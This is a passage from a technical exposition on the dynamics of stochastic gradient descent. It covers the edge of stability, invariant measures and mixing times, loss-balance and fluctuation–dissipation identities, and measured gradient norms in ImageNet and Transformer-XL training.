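The curvature also changes during training. On a quadratic loss, as described earlier, noiseless descent diverges if the curvature is above 2/η. For full-batch gradient descent on deep networks, Cohen and colleagues observed that the sharpness tends to rise until it is close to 2/η and then hovers there while training continues. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) summarizes these observations, known as the edge of stability.

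A loss with two weights shows why the iterates don't diverge. Let L(x, y) = ½yx² − py, where p is a small positive number. Here y is the curvature in the x direction, and the term −py rewards raising it. The updates are

x ← (1 − ηy)x,  y ← y + ηp − ηx²/2.

Suppose η = 0.1 and p = 0.02, with x starting small and y starting just under 20, which is 2/η. At first y rises by about 0.002 per update. Once y passes 20, x flips sign at every update and grows, until the term ηx²/2 pushes y back down. That term cancels the upward push on y when |x| = 0.2. This feedback, called self-stabilization, keeps y cycling around 20.

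The oscillation is fast and the rest of training is slow, so one can try to average the oscillation out. This gives the central flow, which follows the gradient of the loss continuously but keeps the sharpness at or below 2/η. Its original derivation was heuristic. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) identifies a regime where the loss forms a sharp valley and the central flow is the formal limit of gradient descent.

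*Edge Flow* (2026) compares full-batch gradient descent on a convolutional network with two flows, the central flow and a variant of it. Both flows tracked the training loss and the other metrics. The variant gives the size of the oscillation its own equation, so the oscillation lags behind the sharpness and the variant reproduces the overshoot when the sharpness first reaches 2/η. The central flow leaves out this overshoot because it holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η.

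At the edge of stability, the sharpness and the size of the oscillation can look steady while the weights move along the flow and the loss slowly falls. Someone watching only the fast oscillation might wrongly conclude that training had reached its invariant measure.

With mini-batches, the relevant curvature is that of the batch. On a quadratic loss, a step of size η along the batch gradient g changes the loss on that same batch by

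−η‖g‖²(1 − ηs/2),

where s is the batch's curvature in the direction of g. At s = 2/η the step no longer lowers the loss even on the examples that produced it. Andreyev and Beneventano, in *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024), call the average of s over batches the batch sharpness. They found that this quantity rises to about 2/η and stays there, while the sharpness of the full loss can remain lower.

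Suppose two examples have losses ½aθ₁² and ½aθ₂², where θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two weights. Each example's loss has curvature a along its own gradient, but the training loss is their average and has curvature a/2. SGD multiplies one of the weights by 1 − ηa at each update, so it becomes unstable at a = 2/η, when the full-batch sharpness is only 1/η. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) proposes a general mechanism for the gap between these two values.

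The loss can oscillate even when training is not at the edge of stability. In the two-point example with η = ½, noise keeps the loss fluctuating forever, although the curvature is 1, well below the limit of 4.

### A schedule that moves the target

A schedule adds another difficulty, because each change of step size changes the invariant measure. In the Gibbs account, the long-run density is proportional to exp(−L/T). Let σ² = 2, so that the temperature T equals the step size η. Suppose two basins have equal curvature, and their minima lie 1.0 and 1.1 below the barrier. If we ignore factors outside the exponentials, the numbers are as follows.

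| Step size | Share of runs in the deeper basin under the invariant measure | Updates to leave the shallower basin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73% | 22,000 |
| 0.05 | 88% | 5 × 10⁸ |

A stage of 450,000 updates at η = 0.1 is long enough for the share of runs in the deeper basin to reach 73%. At η = 0.05 the share should eventually rise to 88%, but in a second stage of the same length only about one in a thousand of the runs in the shallower basin crosses. The share therefore stays near 73%, and almost every run ends in the basin it was in when the step size dropped.

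Within a basin, the weights adapt much faster. After the step size drops to η, the variance in a direction with curvature h approaches its new value in about 1/(2ηh) updates. At η = 0.01, that is 50 updates for h = 1 but 500,000 for h = 0.0001. The steep directions therefore settle almost at once, but when training ends, the flattest may still have the spread they had at the larger step size.

Ozgul and colleagues explain why decaying the step size helps. Each phase of their schedule uses a smaller step size than the previous phase and starts from the distribution that phase left. Convergence from the worst possible start takes exponentially long, but if the step size falls slowly, each phase starts close to its target distribution and avoids the worst case. Their polynomial running time therefore depends on the whole schedule, not only on its final step size.

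Noise may matter less than this view implies. The study of deep linear networks cites experiments by Vyas and colleagues on convolutional networks and transformers (the architecture behind most language models), in which networks that switched from high to low noise during training converged to the same solution as networks with low noise throughout. SGD would then mostly follow the path of noiseless training, with some random fluctuations added. Training would still be a transient, but its outcome would depend little on the noise.

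### Drift and time asymmetry in CIFAR networks

Itin tested directly for stationarity in networks small enough to train for millions of updates. The main network was the narrow ResNet-18 from the ideal-gas experiments, trained with a constant step size, momentum and independently drawn batches of 128 images. The measurements cover the last 40% of each run.

On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, one setting was still sharpening after 400,000 updates. The squared full gradient and two curvature statistics rose by 10% to 59% over the measurement window. Itin then reran every setting for 2 million updates. Six such statistics still rose, by a median of 4% to 19% over the last 800,000 updates. Each combined rise was 2.2 to 3.1 standard errors above zero. Ratios between the statistics showed no clear drift. On CIFAR-10, in runs of 200,000 updates, a joint test found no significant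 drift, although one ratio changed between the two halves of the window (p ≈ 0.03).

These networks are unusual in that a fixed output layer kept the training loss on CIFAR-100 between 3.5 and 3.9, where random guessing gives 4.6, and the test accuracy was only 19% to 29%. The measurements are good evidence that curvature statistics can keep drifting after millions of updates at a constant step size, but they don't show how large the drift is in a well-trained classifier.

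Itin also compared runs that differed only in their random seed. Their squared weight lengths differed by 3% to 10%, while the standard errors were 0.1% to 1%. Either the runs were too short or they settled into different invariant measures, and the data fit both explanations.

The second set of measurements concerns the direction of time. Let θ and θ′ be consecutive weights, and let H be the Hessian. Itin's measure is

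A = (θ′ − θ)ᵀ [H(θ′) − H(θ)] (θ′ − θ),

the change in curvature over an update, measured along the update itself. Swapping θ and θ′ reverses the sign of A. If every move were as frequent as its reverse, as in physical equilibrium, the average of A would be zero.

The average was negative in all twelve CIFAR-10 runs and in eleven of the twelve CIFAR-100 runs. It was clearly different from zero in 16 of the 22 runs left after excluding two in which some channels of the network had collapsed. In a typical case, a CIFAR-10 network with a smooth activation function, the curvature along the update was about 4% lower after the update than before it. Itin also computed a lower bound on the relative entropy between forward and reversed pairs of weights, which is zero for a reversible process. In the clear cases the estimates were 0.07 to 0.22 on CIFAR-10 and 0.06 to 0.54 on CIFAR-100.

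The slow drift can't cause this asymmetry, because even a 19% rise over 800,000 updates is far too small per update to matter beside a 4% change, and the drift has the opposite sign. The asymmetry is therefore evidence against equilibrium, but it has no bearing on whether the distribution has stopped changing. The two-point example is also irreversible, and its distribution settles within a few dozen updates.

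The sign of A can vary. In a small network trained to imitate a fixed network, the average differed from zero by 13 to 277 standard errors in every run, and it was positive for some activation functions and negative for others. Itin does not know why the sign changes.

### When the starting point decides the outcome

So far, slowness has been the obstacle. With bounded noise, a run may be unable to reach other basins at all, as in the double-well example of Shirokoff and Zaleski. A simpler loss, ½(|θ| − 1)², with minima at 1 and −1, allows an exact calculation. As before, each update includes a push of ηλ to the left or right. For positive θ, the distance x = θ − 1 follows

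x ← (1 − η)x ± ηλ.

Suppose η = ½ and λ = 0.9. If x starts between −0.9 and 0.9, it stays there, and its invariant measure is uniform on that interval, by the same argument as in the two-point example. A run that starts at any positive weight stays positive. One invariant measure is therefore uniform on [0.1, 1.9] and another on [−1.9, −0.1]. The sign of the starting weight determines which one a run approaches. The two minima have equal loss here, but if the loss were tilted slightly, one basin would be worse and runs in it still could not leave.

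Once λ rises above 1, the pushes can carry the weight past 0, and both basins belong to a single invariant measure. Crossing requires a run of pushes in the same direction. It takes about 20 updates on average at λ = 1.1 and about two million at λ = 1.000001. A training run of 450,000 updates at λ = 1.000001 would therefore look the same as one at λ = 0.9, even though its invariant measure is unique. A uniqueness theorem therefore has little practical value unless it comes with a mixing time.

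The step size can also merge the basins. Chandramoorthy and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently large constant step size may make time averages independent of where a run starts. In the example, with λ = 0.9 and η = 1.2, the update from a positive weight is θ ← 1.2 − 0.2θ ± 1.08. Any weight above 0.6 now has an even chance of becoming negative at the next update, so runs keep moving between the basins.

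Even without barriers, a network's weights can also depend permanently on their initialization. Ziyin and colleagues studied networks that add up several chains, each a product of one weight per layer, and multiply the sum by the input. Using a continuous-time model of SGD, they found that some chains may die out and that the rest all end with the same sign. In a two-layer network, the ratio between any two surviving chains then stays constant, which preserves information about the initialization, but the formula for the distribution of the sum does not depend on how many chains survive. In a three-layer network, the formula does depend on this number, which can be anything from one to the full width, depending on the initialization. The exponent in the density is multiplied by the cube root of the number of surviving chains, so eight surviving chains give the same exponential factor as one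 chain at half the temperature.

### Where SGD provably forgets its start

The clearest results concern strongly convex losses, which have a single basin. One is the 2026 theorem for plain SGD described earlier. For SGD with momentum, *A Nonlinear Time-Series Theory for Constant-step SGD with Momentum* (Lee, Zummo and Wu, 2026) proves that the weights and velocity together have a unique invariant distribution. Two runs on the same data approach each other geometrically, even for some kinds of noise with infinite variance. For small steps, each update multiplies the distance between them by about 1 − μη, where μ is the smallest curvature and η is the step size adjusted for momentum.

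One of their sufficient conditions is that the raw step size, before this allowance, is below

2μ(1 − β)² / (L²(1 + β)),

where β is the momentum and L bounds how fast the stochastic gradient changes with the weights. At β = 0.9 this is about 0.01μ/L². Geometric forgetting can still be slow. If η is around μ/L², the distance shrinks by a constant factor only every (L/μ)² updates, which is a million when L/μ = 1,000.

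Flat minima slow convergence to the invariant measure further. In *Scaling Limits of Constant-Stepsize SGD at Flat Minima*, Zhang, Mao and Mukherjee (2026) study convex losses that behave like |θ|ᵐ near the minimum, where m = 2 is the quadratic case. They prove that the invariant measure is unique for small steps and that each update multiplies the distance to it by at most 1 − cηᵐ⁻¹, for a constant c. At η = 0.01, that means hundreds of updates for m = 2 but possibly millions for m = 4. The bound is probably pessimistic. They also show that the weights spread over a distance of order η^(1/m), and at that distance the gradient's pull and the noise both act over roughly η^(−3/2) updates for m = 4, or about a thousand. By either estimate, convergence takes longer at a quartic minimum than at a quadratic one.

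The loss of a deep network is not convex, but normalization may speed up mixing. In *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses* (2020), Li, Lyu and Arora conjectured that networks with normalization layers and weight decay reach equilibrium in a number of updates proportional to 1/(ηγ), where η is the learning rate and γ is the weight decay constant. They support this Fast Equilibrium Conjecture with experiments and an informal mathematical argument. The general bound for Langevin dynamics, by contrast, is exponential in 1/η. At η = 0.1 and γ = 10⁻⁴, the conjecture gives a time of order 100,000 updates, which is within reach of an ordinary run.

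The length of the weights is easier to analyse than their direction. *Spherical Motion Dynamics* (2020) proves that the squared length converges geometrically to a neighbourhood of a predicted value, provided the gradient (rescaled to unit weight length) stays steady in size. The result doesn't require the network to be near an optimum. In the balance between gradient steps and weight decay described earlier, the fourth power of the length approaches its equilibrium in about 1/(4ηγ) updates.

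For comparison, each of the three stages in the ImageNet recipe lasts about 150,000 updates. With γ = 10⁻⁴ and no momentum, the times for the three step sizes are 25,000, 250,000 and 2.5 million updates. A momentum of 0.9 in its usual form makes the effective steps ten times larger and the times ten times shorter. Even then, more than half of the gap in the fourth power remains at the end of the last stage. *Rotational Equilibrium* likewise notes that the length can fall out of equilibrium after a sudden change of step size, or when the step size is too small.

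### The learned function may settle before the weights

Exchanging two hidden units, along with their connections, changes a network's weights but not its output, so a single layer of 64 units has 64!, or about 10⁸⁹, equivalent orderings. Two training runs may therefore reach very different weights and still compute similar functions. Chandramoorthy and colleagues conclude that it is more realistic to expect one ergodic measure over functions than over weights. Their theory needs only the weaker assumption that time averages of the loss don't depend on where training starts, but this must hold separately for every possible example.

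Their evidence is the VGG16 experiment described earlier, in which four runs on CIFAR-10 took different paths but the running averages of their test accuracy came together. The runs started from different initializations and used a batch size of 128, a step size of 0.01 and a momentum of 0.9. The paths show the second-layer weights projected onto a plane.

The result fits the assumption but tests only a small part of it. Two networks with 90% accuracy can misclassify entirely different images, and their time-averaged losses on those images would then differ, so comparing the averages image by image would be a much stronger test. The projection is also a weak measure of how far apart the runs are, because its last step, t-SNE, preserves neighbourhoods better than distances. The three-layer networks of Ziyin and colleagues are a theoretical counterexample, since their functions depend on where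 training starts.

### What would settle the question for large models

The most direct experiment is to interrupt the schedule, continue training from two checkpoints with different histories at the same constant step size, and record each run's loss on several thousand fixed held-out examples. For example, one checkpoint might have just come from a larger step size, while the other has spent a while at a smaller one. If the two runs' time-averaged losses converge to the same value on each example, the number of updates this takes is the mixing time for the network's outputs at that step size. Starting from two independent initializations would make the test harder to pass and more informative.

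The next step is to compare this mixing time with how quickly the schedule lowers the step size. A cosine schedule over a million updates halves the step size after 500,000 updates, again after another 167,000, and a third time after another 103,000. If the mixing time grows like 1/(ηγ), it doubles with each halving, so a run that stays close to its changing invariant measure early on may lag behind it near the end. Repeating the experiment at several points in the schedule would show when that happens.

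A second test is to measure how far the weights move in 10,000 updates, starting at several different times in a single run at a constant step size. If the distance keeps changing from one starting time to the next, the distribution of the weights is still changing, whatever the loss curve looks like. A steady distance doesn't show that the distribution has stopped changing, because a run trapped in one basin would also produce one.

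If the averages in the first experiment remain different, the experiment can't distinguish between several invariant measures and a single one that takes too long to reach. Either way, the person training the model gets a network that depends on its training history as well as on its final step size.

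## What it means that the change in loss goes to zero

Zhang and colleagues prove that the average change in the loss goes to zero, whether or not a run still depends on its starting point. Their theorems show that if one more update were taken from each set of weights visited so far, the loss would stay the same on average. People can also take the result to mean that the average change per update over the run is small, which is true of every bounded loss, or that the loss approaches a limit, which can be false.

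### Two averages that hardly constrain a run

The average change in loss over a run is the last loss minus the first, divided by the number of updates, because the losses in between cancel. If an image classifier with 1,000 classes starts at a loss of 6.9 and reaches 2.5 after 450,000 updates, its average change is −4.4/450,000, or about −10⁻⁵ per update. The average would be the same whether the loss fell to 2.5 in the first epoch and stayed there, fell in a straight line and was still falling when training stopped, or fell to 1 and climbed back to 2.5.

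The theorem concerns the expected change from one more update, averaged over the weights that the run visits. This differs from the first average only by noise, which averages out as the run gets longer. For the loss alone, the theorem is therefore about as weak as the arithmetic, and its bound is looser. If the loss stays between 0 and 10, the bound computed earlier for a run of this length is 0.024, about 2,400 times the average change in a run that may have been learning the whole time.

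The theorem also covers every other bounded function of the weights, which makes it more useful. When the distribution of the weights visited in a run is close to an invariant measure, equations that hold exactly under that measure hold approximately for the run.

### A loss without a limit

Suppose the loss after update t is 2 + sin(log t). It changes by at most about 1/t per update, so both the changes and their average go to zero. But the loss keeps moving between 1 and 3. It is 3 at update 2,576, 1 at update 59,610 and 3 again at about update 1.38 million. Each swing between 1 and 3 takes about 22 times as many updates as all the training before it.

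Averaging over time doesn't help. The average loss up to update T is approximately

2 + ½[sin(log T) − cos(log T)],

which keeps moving between 1.29 and 2.71. At update 450,000 the loss would be 2.44 and rising by about 0.01 per epoch of 5,000 updates, which could easily pass for a plateau.

That loss is only a formula, with no training behind it. For an example with a fixed update rule, Zhang and colleagues cite a counterexample that they credit to Jean-Christophe Yoccoz. Its author is Michel Herman; F. Laudenbach and Yoccoz prepared the note from Herman's archives. Herman, in *An example of non convergence of Birkhoff sums*, follows a point with two coordinates, a position a on a circle (measured in turns) and a small positive number r. The update is

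a ← a + r,  r ← r/(1 + r).

If r starts at 1/100, it equals 1/(100 + n) after n updates. The steps around the circle shrink like 1/n, but their sum grows like log n, so the point keeps circling forever. Each turn takes about e ≈ 2.7 times as many updates as the previous one.

Now take a smooth function φ that equals 1 near the point a = 0, r = 0 and 0 farther away. Late in the run, the point spends a tenth of each turn where φ = 1, and this multiplies the number of updates so far by e^0.1. It also spends four fifths of each turn where φ = 0, which multiplies the number by e^0.8. If the running average of φ had a limit m, the stretch where φ = 1 would require

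m = e^(−0.1) m + (1 − e^(−0.1)),

which gives m = 1. The stretch where φ = 0 would require m = e^(−0.8) m, which gives m = 0. So the running average has no limit. If φ were exactly 1 on a tenth of the circle and 0 elsewhere, the average would swing between about 0.06 and 0.15 forever.

The change in φ per update still goes to zero, and the theorem on invariant measures still applies. When r = 0 the point doesn't move, so every distribution on the circle r = 0 is invariant. The empirical measure approaches this family of distributions but doesn't converge to any one of them.

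Herman's update isn't gradient descent on a loss. Noiseless gradient descent can't produce this behaviour in the loss if the curvature never exceeds β and the step size η is below 2/β, because the loss then never rises and so has a limit if it is bounded below. A counterexample for training would need noise or larger steps. With noise, the loss of a single run usually has no limit, as in the two-point example, although its time average may have one.

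### The loss that each update removes and adds

If the weights follow an invariant measure, we can work out what keeps the average loss constant. Let H be the Hessian of the training loss. An update from θ along the mini-batch gradient g changes the loss to

L(θ − ηg) = L(θ) − η ∇L·g + (η²/2) gᵀHg + higher-order terms.

Averaged over batches, ∇L·g becomes ‖∇L‖². Averaged over the invariant measure as well, the loss is the same before and after the update, so L cancels. With angle brackets for both averages, what remains is

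⟨‖∇L‖²⟩ = (η/2) ⟨gᵀHg⟩ + higher-order terms.

This is the balance identity for the loss. When both sides are multiplied by η, the left side is the loss that an average update removes by following the slope, and the right side is the loss it adds because the surface curves upward along the step. Part of the added loss comes from the full gradient overshooting, and the rest comes from batch noise. When the loss is steady but the gradient is nonzero, the removed and added loss cancel on average.

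In the two-point example at η = ½, the curvature is 1 and the mean squared full gradient is 1/12. The gradient noise has variance ¼, so ⟨g²⟩ = 1/12 + 1/4 = 1/3. The right side is then ½ · ½ · ⅓ = 1/12, which equals the mean squared full gradient. Each update removes 1/24 from the loss on average and adds 1/24 back. A quarter of the increase comes from overshooting and three quarters from noise. Because the loss is quadratic, the identity is exact for this example at every step size below 2. At η = 2/3, where the invariant measure is supported on a Cantor set, both sides are 1/8.

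Zhang and colleagues derive the identity without dropping the higher-order terms, by averaging the Hessian along the whole step from θ to θ − ηg. The Hessian a fraction s of the way along should have weight 1 − s, because curvature there affects the slope only over the rest of the step. These weights average ½. Their printed equation omits the weight and therefore the factor ½, so it would give 1/6 instead of 1/12 in the two-point example. The line before that equation also has a sign error.

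The paper simplifies its equation to (gradient norm)² = η × sharpness × (mean squared size of g), and uses it to suggest why sharpness might vary inversely with the step size. The simplified equation is missing a factor of ½, which doesn't affect that proportionality but would change any gradient norm predicted from the equation.

The weighting of the curvature along each step matters when steps are large. In the sine example at η = 0.025, the iterates alternate between two points where the squared gradient is about 8,190. The curvature along the gradient at those points is 42.6, so the leading term gives only 4,360 of the 8,190 needed. But each step crosses the bottom of a valley, where the curvature is 100, and the weighted average along the step is 80. With that average the identity balances, since (0.025/2) × 80 × 8,190 = 8,190.

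The value 80 is 2/η. Without noise, g is the full gradient, so both sides contain ‖∇L‖² and can balance only if the curvature along the steps averages 2/η. Noiseless training with a steady average loss and a nonzero gradient must therefore be at this threshold, and Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness hovers there.

### Why the balance is no sign that training has settled

If the loss is still falling, the two sides differ by the average decrease per update divided by η:

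⟨‖∇L‖²⟩ − (η/2)⟨gᵀHg⟩ = (decrease per update)/η.

In the run where the loss falls from 6.9 to 2.5, the average decrease per step is 10⁻⁵, so at η = 0.1 the right side is 10⁻⁴. Zhang and colleagues measured gradient norms between 0.4 and 0.5 on ImageNet at this step size, so the squared norm is about 0.2. If we ignore momentum, the two sides would agree to one part in 2,000, even though the network was learning throughout the run.

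In *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev and Beneventano track the ratio of the average of gᵀHg to ‖∇L‖², which should be near 2/η by the balance identity. They found that it was near 2/η through most of training, including the period when the curvature was still rising. The ratio doesn't measure curvature. In the two-point example, it equals 2/η = 4, although the curvature is 1.

They distinguish two causes of oscillation that produce this ratio. Batch noise can keep the weights moving around a minimum at any curvature, or the curvature can be so high that each step overshoots the valley. To tell the two apart, they raise the step size or shrink the batch. Noise-driven oscillations then grow and quickly settle at a larger size, while curvature-driven ones make the loss spike before it recovers. On a quadratic loss with one weight and curvature 1, the ratio stayed at 2/η for every step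 size η they tried below 2, and the weight diverged at step sizes above 2.

### Fluctuation–dissipation relations

The loss is not the only quantity whose average stays constant under an invariant measure. *Fluctuation-dissipation relations for stochastic gradient descent* (Yaida, 2018) applies the same reasoning to other functions of the weights. The derivation assumes that batches are independent and that the distribution of the weights has stopped changing. It does not require Gaussian noise or a quadratic or convex loss.

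Applied to the weights themselves, it gives ⟨∇L⟩ = 0. The gradients at different times cancel, even if a typical gradient is large. Applied to the squared length of the weights, it uses

‖θ − ηg‖² = ‖θ‖² − 2η θ·g + η²‖g‖²,

and gives

⟨θ·∇L⟩ = (η/2) ⟨‖g‖²⟩.

In physics, a fluctuation–dissipation relation connects the random kicks that water molecules give a pollen grain with the drag that slows it down. In stochastic gradient descent, the kicks come from random batches, and the pull of the gradient replaces the drag. In the two-point example, both sides of the relation equal 1/12.

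This relation takes much less computation to check than the balance of the loss, which needs the Hessian and the full gradient, because training code already has θ and g at every update. Yaida compared the two sides, averaged over the second half of the run so far, for a fully connected network on handwritten digits and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The two averages converged to each other at η = 0.1 and again after each of several cuts in the step size, taking longer at smaller steps. The experiments drew batches from reshuffled data, so they don't quite match the assumption of independent batches.

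Yaida also used the condition that the average change in loss is zero to study the shape of the loss surface. If the loss is quadratic and the noise is constant, the mean squared gradient should be proportional to the step size η when η is small. This held roughly for the digits network up to about η = 0.01, but for the CIFAR-10 network the relationship deviated from a straight line even near η = 0.001. Yaida takes this as evidence that the quadratic approximation fails there.

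The bend could also come from steps that are large relative to the curvature. In the two-point example, the loss is exactly quadratic and the noise is constant, but the mean squared gradient is η/(4(2 − η)). At η = ½ this is a third larger than a straight line fitted at small η would predict. For networks near the edge of stability, steps are that large in the sharpest directions.

### Using the relation to decide when to cut the step size

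Yaida proposed a schedule based on the length relation. At the end of each epoch, the training code compares the two averages. If they agree to within 1%, it cuts the step size by 10% and restarts the averages. On both networks, this schedule reached accuracy comparable to a preset schedule that cut the step size tenfold every 100 epochs, and it beat the adaptive optimizer AMSGrad.

The idea of testing for stationarity is older. *Statistical Adaptive Stochastic Gradient Methods* (2020) traces automatic step-size cuts to Kesten in 1958, who used sign changes in the inner product of consecutive gradients as the signal. Pflug derived a stationarity condition for quadratic losses in the 1980s and used it to trigger cuts.

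*Using Statistics to Automate Stochastic Optimization* (2019) points out that Yaida's rule ignores how noisy the averages are, which can make the schedules erratic. Its method, SASA, replaces the fixed threshold with a hypothesis test and was competitive with hand-tuned schedules on several deep learning tasks. The 2020 paper extends the test to more optimizers. Its method, SALSA, matched a hand-tuned schedule on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet when started from three different step sizes.

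For plain SGD, *Principles of Statistical Inference in Online Problems* (2022) writes the quantity under test as

d = θ·g − (η/2)‖g‖²,

which has mean zero at stationarity. By the expansion of ‖θ − ηg‖² above, d is exactly the decrease in ‖θ‖² over that update, divided by 2η. When we average d over n updates, the intermediate lengths cancel, and only the squared length at the start minus the squared length at the end remains, divided by 2ηn. The test therefore asks whether the weights have become longer or shorter. A run can pass it while the weights change direction and the loss falls. Yaida does warn that the relations are necessary for stationarity but not sufficient.

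This is a serious limitation for scale-invariant weights. The gradient of the loss is perpendicular to θ, so with weight decay γ the relation becomes approximately γ⟨‖θ‖²⟩ = (η/2)⟨‖g‖²⟩, where g now excludes the weight-decay term. This is the balance described earlier that sets the length of the weights. It gives no direct information about their direction, the only property of these weights that affects the network's output.

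The length test can still detect changes in the weights that don't show up in the loss. In the earlier example with losses θ and −θ, the weight does a random walk and the training loss is zero everywhere. The balance of the loss holds because both sides are 0. But ⟨θ·∇L⟩ is 0 while (η/2)⟨‖g‖²⟩ is η/2, so the length relation fails, as it should when the weights keep spreading out forever.

According to *Principles of Statistical Inference in Online Problems*, the test also has a built-in bias. It assumes stationarity by default and lowers the step size unless the data contradict that assumption. A short or noisy record rarely does, so the step size can drop too early.

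### Adding weight decay and momentum

Itin extended the balance of the loss to the optimizers that people use in practice. Let v be the direction of the update including weight decay, so that θ moves by −ηv. With momentum, v = m + γθ, where m is a running average of recent mini-batch gradients. Then

⟨∇L·v⟩ = (η/2)⟨vᵀHv⟩ + (R − D)/η,

where R is the average of the higher-order terms and D is the average change in the loss per update. The equation holds for any network, and because it includes D, it holds during training that has not settled. It would hold for a run of any quality, so agreement between measured values of the two sides checks only the measurements. The informative part is the size of each term.

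Itin measured the higher-order terms in the narrow ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. For plain SGD with ηγ up to 10⁻³, the mean squared gradient was 11% to 20% below the value for a quadratic loss with the same noise and curvature. At ηγ between 0.002 and 0.005, it was 36% below. The higher-order terms account for these gaps, so the leading-order identity is a fair approximation for such networks only when ηγ is small.

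Momentum changes where the added loss comes from. A random kick stays in the running average and pushes the weights for several updates. The full gradient at the new position then tends to point against the kick. On a quadratic loss with little weight decay, ⟨∇L·m⟩ (with m taken before the update) is therefore negative, and at momentum 0.9 it equals −⟨‖∇L‖²⟩/19. If the curvature is far from the stability threshold, about 95% of the noise term in the balance then comes from kicks stored at earlier updates. Checking the balance on a run with momentum therefore requires v, not just the latest gradient.

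Schmid and Murray follow the mean and covariance of the weights while these are still changing, so their equations describe the approach to such a balance. The equations are approximate because they rely on the distribution staying close to Gaussian.

### What a smaller step size guarantees

When the loss levels off, practitioners usually cut the step size, and the loss falls again. Theorem 5.2 of Zhang and colleagues gives a partial explanation. It applies when the weights follow an invariant measure for step size η in a bounded region, the loss has continuous second derivatives, and the mean squared gradient, δ = ⟨‖∇L‖²⟩, is not zero. Switching to a sufficiently small step size η′ then lowers the expected loss on the next update.

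The reason is that the loss an update removes is proportional to the step size, while the loss it adds is proportional to its square. The expected change is

−η′δ + (η′²/2)⟨gᵀHg⟩ + higher-order terms.

If the curvature is at most K, the change is negative whenever η′ is below 2δ/(K⟨‖g‖²⟩). If the loss is quadratic, the balance identity also gives ⟨gᵀHg⟩ = 2δ/η, and the change becomes

−η′δ(1 − η′/η).

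Any step size between 0 and η then lowers the loss at once, and the best choice for a single update is η/2.

In the two-point example with η = ½, the expected change in loss is −η′/12 + η′²/6, which is negative for every η′ below ½. At η′ = ¼ it is −1/96, so one update lowers the mean loss from 0.1667 to 0.1563. If training continues at ¼, the mean loss keeps falling to 0.1429.

That continued fall depends on the curvature and the noise staying the same. The theorem covers only the first update because afterwards the weights no longer follow the old invariant measure, and the averages in the formula change. In networks, the curvature often rises to meet the smaller step size. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* estimates where it stops by balancing two quantities, the sharpness and the squared oscillation along the sharpest direction. Let a be the rate at which following the gradient raises the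 sharpness, b the strength with which oscillation lowers it, and s² the noise variance along that direction. The sharpness then settles near

2/η − ηbs²/(4a).

Cutting η tenfold makes the first term ten times larger and, if a, b and s² don't change, the second term ten times smaller. The added loss per squared gradient, which the smaller step reduced, can then increase again.

For the loss ½yx² − py from the discussion of the edge of stability, the gain from lowering the step size can disappear. If p = 0.02 and there is no noise, then for every step size η, gradient descent has a cycle in which y stays at 2/η, x alternates between 0.2 and −0.2, and the loss is 0. When η = 0.1, y is 20 and the gradient norm is 4. If η then drops to 0.01, the first update moves x from 0.2 to 0.16 and lowers the loss from 0 to −0.144. But on the cycle for η = 0.01, y is 200, the loss is again 0, and the gradient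 norm is 40.

A run needn't reach that cycle for the gain to be temporary. One update at step size η changes y² by

−2ηL + η²(x²/2 − p)².

If the run stays bounded, the average change in y² goes to zero, so the long-run average of L equals η/2 times the average of (x²/2 − p)², which is never negative. The loss of −0.144 therefore can't last forever, but it can last a long time. After the cut, y rises by at most 0.0002 per update, so it needs at least 900,000 updates, twice the length of the ImageNet run, to climb from 20 to 200, and the loss stays below 0 throughout.

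## Whether the gradient stays away from zero in real training

The balance identity is consistent with a steady loss and a gradient that stays large, but also with a run that stops at a point where every batch gradient is zero. Finding out which happens in a real network requires measurements.

### ImageNet and WikiText-103

The standard ResNet101 recipe cuts the step size tenfold every 30 epochs. Zhang and colleagues found that the loss flattened within each stage while the gradient norm hardly changed, staying between about 0.2 and 0.6. They then trained the same network at constant step sizes. The ranges below come from their plots, so they are approximate.

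| Step size | Epochs | Full gradient norm | Gradient noise | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 | 0.40–0.50 | 3.2–4.0 | level |
| 0.01 | 90 | 0.6–1.2 | 8–10 | still falling |
| 0.01 | 300 | 0.6–1.0 | 8–11 | no clear progress after about epoch 50 |
| 0.001 | 90 | 0.5–2.0 | 12–16 | still falling |

The gradient never approached zero, and smaller step sizes gave larger gradients. A network that is still learning should have a nonzero gradient, so only the run at step size 0.1 and the 300-epoch run at 0.01 show the long-run behavior of training. The run at 0.001 was not extended, so its large gradient may only reflect slow progress.

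Zhang and colleagues also trained Transformer-XL, a language model, on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They used four attention layers instead of the usual six, and compared a cosine schedule with three constant step sizes over 200,000 updates. The gradient norm never fell much below 0.2. It peaked at about 0.6 with the smallest constant step size and about 1.25 with the largest, so there is no sign in this model that smaller steps lead to larger gradients. The official training code uses the adaptive optimizer Adam, so the result isn't direct evidence about SGD. They also argue that kinks can't be the cause because the model is differentiable, but the official code uses ReLU units, which have kinks, in its feed-forward layers.

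### Checking the estimate

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs, so they estimated the full gradient from a random sample. A sample overstates the norm. If the gradients of single examples have variance σ² around the full gradient, the squared norm of an average over m examples is, in expectation,

‖∇L‖² + σ²/m.

Even at a stationary point, the estimate would be about σ/√m.

They tested this at a point in training where the loss was between 2.4 and 2.5, doubling the sample each time up to about 160,000 photographs. The estimated norm went 2.68, 2.04, 1.55, 1.16, 0.96, 0.82, 0.76, 0.72, 0.71, 0.70. If the full gradient were zero, each doubling would divide the estimate by √2, reaching 0.12 after nine doublings. The estimates instead fit the formula with a true norm of about 0.69. After subtracting the square of that norm, 0.48, from the squared estimates, the remainder roughly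 halves with each doubling, from 6.7 to 0.01. At the largest sample size, which they also used for the ImageNet measurements, the estimate is only about 1% too high.

The same check is less convincing for Transformer-XL because it was done at a loss of about 5.8, and the runs ended well below that. Later in training, the full gradient may be smaller relative to the noise, and a sample of 900,000 tokens (word pieces) would then overstate its size by more.

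### Where the gradient does vanish

Zhang and colleagues report a counterexample of their own. When they trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and cut the step size by a factor of ten at epochs 100 and 150, the loss, the gradient norm and the noise all went to zero.

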